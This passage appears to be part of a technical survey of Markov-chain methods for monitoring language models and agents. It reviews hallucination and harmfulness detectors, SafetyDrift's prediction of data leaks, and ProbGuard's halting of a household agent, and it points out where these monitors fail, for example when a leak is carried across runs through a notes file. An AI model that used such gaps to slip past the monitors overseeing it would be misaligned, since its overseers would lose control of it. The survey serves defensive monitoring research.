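1. Run the model on a set of prompts and record the outputs of its decoder blocks, the stacked layers of a transformer, at every token. In Llama-7b, 32 blocks with 4,096 numbers each give 131,072 numbers per token.
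2. Reduce these to principal components, and group them with a grid, k-means or a Gaussian mixture.
3. Build a Markov chain from the groups, or fit a hidden Markov model, which treats the groups as noisy signs of a further set of unobserved states.
4. Attach a property to each group. For truthfulness, a second language model, trained as a judge, estimates how likely each answer is to be true. Every recorded state in the answer gets that value, and each group gets the average of its states.
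5. Score a new answer by averaging the values of the groups it passes through.

In one example, the model answers that water vapor is denser than air, which is false. At the word "denser", the model enters a group with a value of 0.01. The average value over the whole answer is 0.04, so LUNA flags the answer.

In step 4, LUNA checks whether an answer has a given property. Checking whether the output stays the same, as Marble does, makes little sense when many wordings are acceptable. One drawback of LUNA's approach is that the judge's mistakes enter the model. The labels are also coarse, because one false word lowers the value of every other word in the answer.

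The Markov assumption is less justified here than in a recurrent network, where it fails only because of grouping. The vectors that LUNA records for the newest token do not include the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens, which also affect what comes next. The recorded vectors would therefore not determine the next ones even without grouping.

On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, LUNA's best AUROC was 0.71 for one model, reached with a grid of only 125 cells, and 0.69 for another. On one set of programming tasks, its best was 0.90. These figures come from the best of 180 settings, chosen using the test results. Average AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 across tasks, excluding settings in which normal and abnormal behaviour did not differ significantly.

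### Scores against simpler detectors

Song and colleagues compare LUNA with two simpler detectors but give no scores. *PoLLMgraph* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with LUNA, supplies them. Its method fits Markov models to fewer than 100 labelled answers, then calculates whether a new answer's trace is more probable for a true answer or a false one. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models with 13 billion parameters. HaluEval is a second set of questions with true and false answers.

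| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the output | 0.52–0.54 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.60–0.65 | 0.62–0.67 |
| Three detectors that read internal activations | 0.59–0.67 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Markov chain on a grid | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.69 |
| Markov chain on a Gaussian mixture | 0.71–0.73 | 0.62–0.68 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.83–0.88 | 0.71–0.75 |

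On HaluEval, the plain chains did little better than checking whether repeated answers agree. The hidden Markov model did better on both sets, though its score largely ignores the order of the states. Its simplified prediction formula makes the probability of each unobserved state depend on whether the answer is false instead of on the previous state, so apart from the starting state, rearranging the groups in a trace leaves the score unchanged. Order still influences how the model learns its unobserved states. In LUNA, hidden Markov models did worse than plain chains, so the advantage probably depends on how the researchers attach the labels.

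A harder test is whether hidden states improve an error detector that already uses the model's output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first built a strong detector from the prompt, the answer's text and form, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. They then added a hidden state. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters recalled identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues, this raised the detector's AUROC by only 0.004. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.039, even after the output detector had access to the full response.

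The recall task left little room for improvement, because in another model the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Li and colleagues used a single vector or an average for each answer, so a Markov model of the whole trace might add more. Their design is still the right way to judge such a model, since a detector that scores 0.85 on its own may only be using information already in the token probabilities.

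### Fewer states for a single property

LUNA's models need hundreds to millions of abstract states. ReGA, by Wei and colleagues, needs only 8 to 64 because it looks for one property, harmfulness, instead of modelling everything in the hidden states. Each abstract state's value is the share of safe texts among the inputs that fall into it. Each transition's value is its probability in a chain built from safe texts only. ReGA adds up these values for the last few tokens and flags an input if the total is low.

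ReGA's average AUROC for prompts was 0.975 on six models with about 7 billion parameters. State values alone gave 0.920 and transition values alone gave 0.865, so the moves between groups seem to add information. But the test texts came from the same two datasets as the training texts, which makes the task easier. On other datasets, at one of the two suggested thresholds, ReGA flagged 87% of harmful inputs and passed 97% of ordinary ones. For Koala, the weakest of the six models in this test, it flagged only 53% of harmful inputs.

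Anyone who reproduces ReGA should check how many tokens the score covers. The stated default is three, so the score can be at most 5 (three states and two transitions), but the published thresholds for one model are 5.27 and 5.34, both above that maximum. The worked example adds up five states and four transitions.

*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) groups whole steps of a model's written reasoning instead of single tokens. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) uses a different test, comparing the transitions counted in a transformer with a known true model.

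### Markov chains of agent runs

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model picks an action, such as reading a file or sending an email, a program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Researchers who build Markov chains of agents usually record these actions and ignore the hidden states. This solves the problem of states that rarely repeat, because agents do only a few kinds of things. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), for example, finds only 6 to 42 kinds of activity in its recordings.

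The same work fits a single state machine perfectly to runs of four chat models on one benchmark, which suggests that the tools and tasks shape the pattern of actions more than the model does. A perfect fit is weak evidence by itself, since a machine that allowed any action at any time would also fit perfectly.

Knowing an agent's current behaviour narrows down the next one only moderately. *Taxi* (2026) sorts the steps of four agents into 29 behaviours. Knowing the current behaviour reduces the uncertainty about the next from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely options. Also knowing the preceding behaviour removes at most another 0.02 bits, so a Markov chain that ignores it loses little.

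To estimate the risk of an unsafe outcome, the analyst makes that outcome an absorbing state, which the chain never leaves. The chance v of reaching it within h steps from state A is then

vₕ(A) = Σ Pr(A → B) vₕ₋₁(B), summed over every state B

where v is always 1 for the unsafe state, and v₀ is 0 for all others. Suppose an agent has a 0.2 chance per step of reading confidential data, and after that a 0.1 chance per step of leaking it. Within five steps, the chance of a leak is 0.15 for an agent that hasn't read the data and 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 for one that has.

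### Predicting data leaks

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses such a chain to predict when a series of harmless-looking actions will end in a violation. Its state has three parts: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed (five levels), the most powerful tool it has used (four levels), and whether its actions can be undone (three levels). Fixed rules map the 60 combinations to five risk levels, the highest of which is a violation. The levels of the first two parts never go down, so the state keeps a short record of the agent's past.

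The data consists of 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate chain for each of four kinds of task, then tested their monitor on 72 runs. It caught 36 of 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 53% of violations and wrongly flagged 38% of safe runs.

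The violation rates for all 357 runs suggest a much simpler monitor.

| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flags every run of the first two kinds would catch 180 of 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of 171 safe runs (12%) without looking at any actions. The chain catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 12% of safe runs, so these results don't show that it learned anything beyond the kind of task. A better test would check whether it can pick out the 20 safe runs among the data-handling tasks.

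This may also explain why the monitor's detection and false alarms stayed exactly the same when it used the two latest risk levels instead of one. The longer memory did raise the accuracy of predicting the next level from 75.3% to 81.6%, and a chi-squared test rejected the Markov assumption.

The labels are another weakness. The rules are based on which tool the agent used, not on what it sent, so an email with all confidential details removed can count as a leak. This may have contributed to the 100% violation rate in communication tasks.

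Dhodapkar and Pishori also conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This follows because their chain has no state for a finished task. In the invented example, an agent that has read the data is certain to leak it eventually. If it also had a 0.1 chance of finishing at each step, the chance of a leak would fall to one half. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) avoids the problem by giving its chain two absorbing states, success and failure.

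### Stopping a household agent

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) defines states by yes-or-no conditions. To enforce a rule against leaving the kitchen for too long with the stove on, it uses three conditions: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the agent has been away too long. These give at most eight states.

To account for missed transitions, ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every transition that the rules of the domain allow before it computes probabilities. If four transitions from a state were recorded and the rules allow five different ones, each transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/9. This keeps rare dangers in the model, but with so little data it can also cause false alarms.

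Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household agent that used GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task. ProbGuard halts the agent when its estimated chance of staying safe drops below a threshold. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. They assume that every run would have been either unsafe or completed without monitoring, because those two rates add up to 100% in the unmonitored runs.

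| Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Unsafe runs prevented | Safe runs halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
| 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |

On this reading, the chain is only modestly better than chance at separating unsafe runs from safe ones, with an AUROC of about 0.63. The strictest setting prevents nearly all unsafe runs, mainly because it halts nearly every run.

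Warning the agent works better than halting it. When ProbGuard added a description of the risk to the agent's prompt at the 0.9 threshold, unsafe runs fell to 14.1% and the agent still completed 47.7% of tasks. A false alarm then only makes the agent recheck its plan. Giving the same warning in every run, without using a chain, would show how much of the benefit comes from the prediction.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report false alarms directly only for a driving system that doesn't use a language model. The rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7, so this result also depends heavily on the threshold. They calculate that guaranteeing an estimate of the household agent's risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and 100,000 runs, far more than the 30 they used. Even then, the guarantee would assume that the chosen conditions capture everything relevant.

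### State in files and tools

That assumption is hard to meet when an agent can store things outside its own text. Suppose an agent copies a password into a notes file on Monday, and on Tuesday a new run emails the file to a supplier. Tuesday's record contains only an ordinary file read and an email. A monitor that starts each run at the lowest level of data exposure would miss the leak unless the file carried a label from Monday. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* states that its chain is not meant to recover every hidden state of the agent or its environment. For a safety monitor, the analyst should at least list what the agent can write to, and include in the state anything a later run can read.

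External state also makes robustness harder to measure. The chains in *SafetyDrift* and *ProbGuard* estimate the risk on tasks like the recorded ones, but not how that risk changes when someone alters a web page or file that the agent reads. An analyst could measure this as Marble does, by returning to a recorded step, changing the input and continuing. For an agent, this means restoring the files, databases and accounts as well as the text. That is feasible in a simulation but often impossible with live services, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

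The analyst also needs repeated runs without the change, because an agent that samples its output can behave differently on identical inputs. If 90% of unchanged runs end safely and one change at one step lowers this to 80%, the analyst needs about 200 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Marble could test thousands of word replacements because each took a single step of a small network, but each test of an agent may take dozens of calls to a large model. An abstract model is therefore most useful here for choosing which steps to test.
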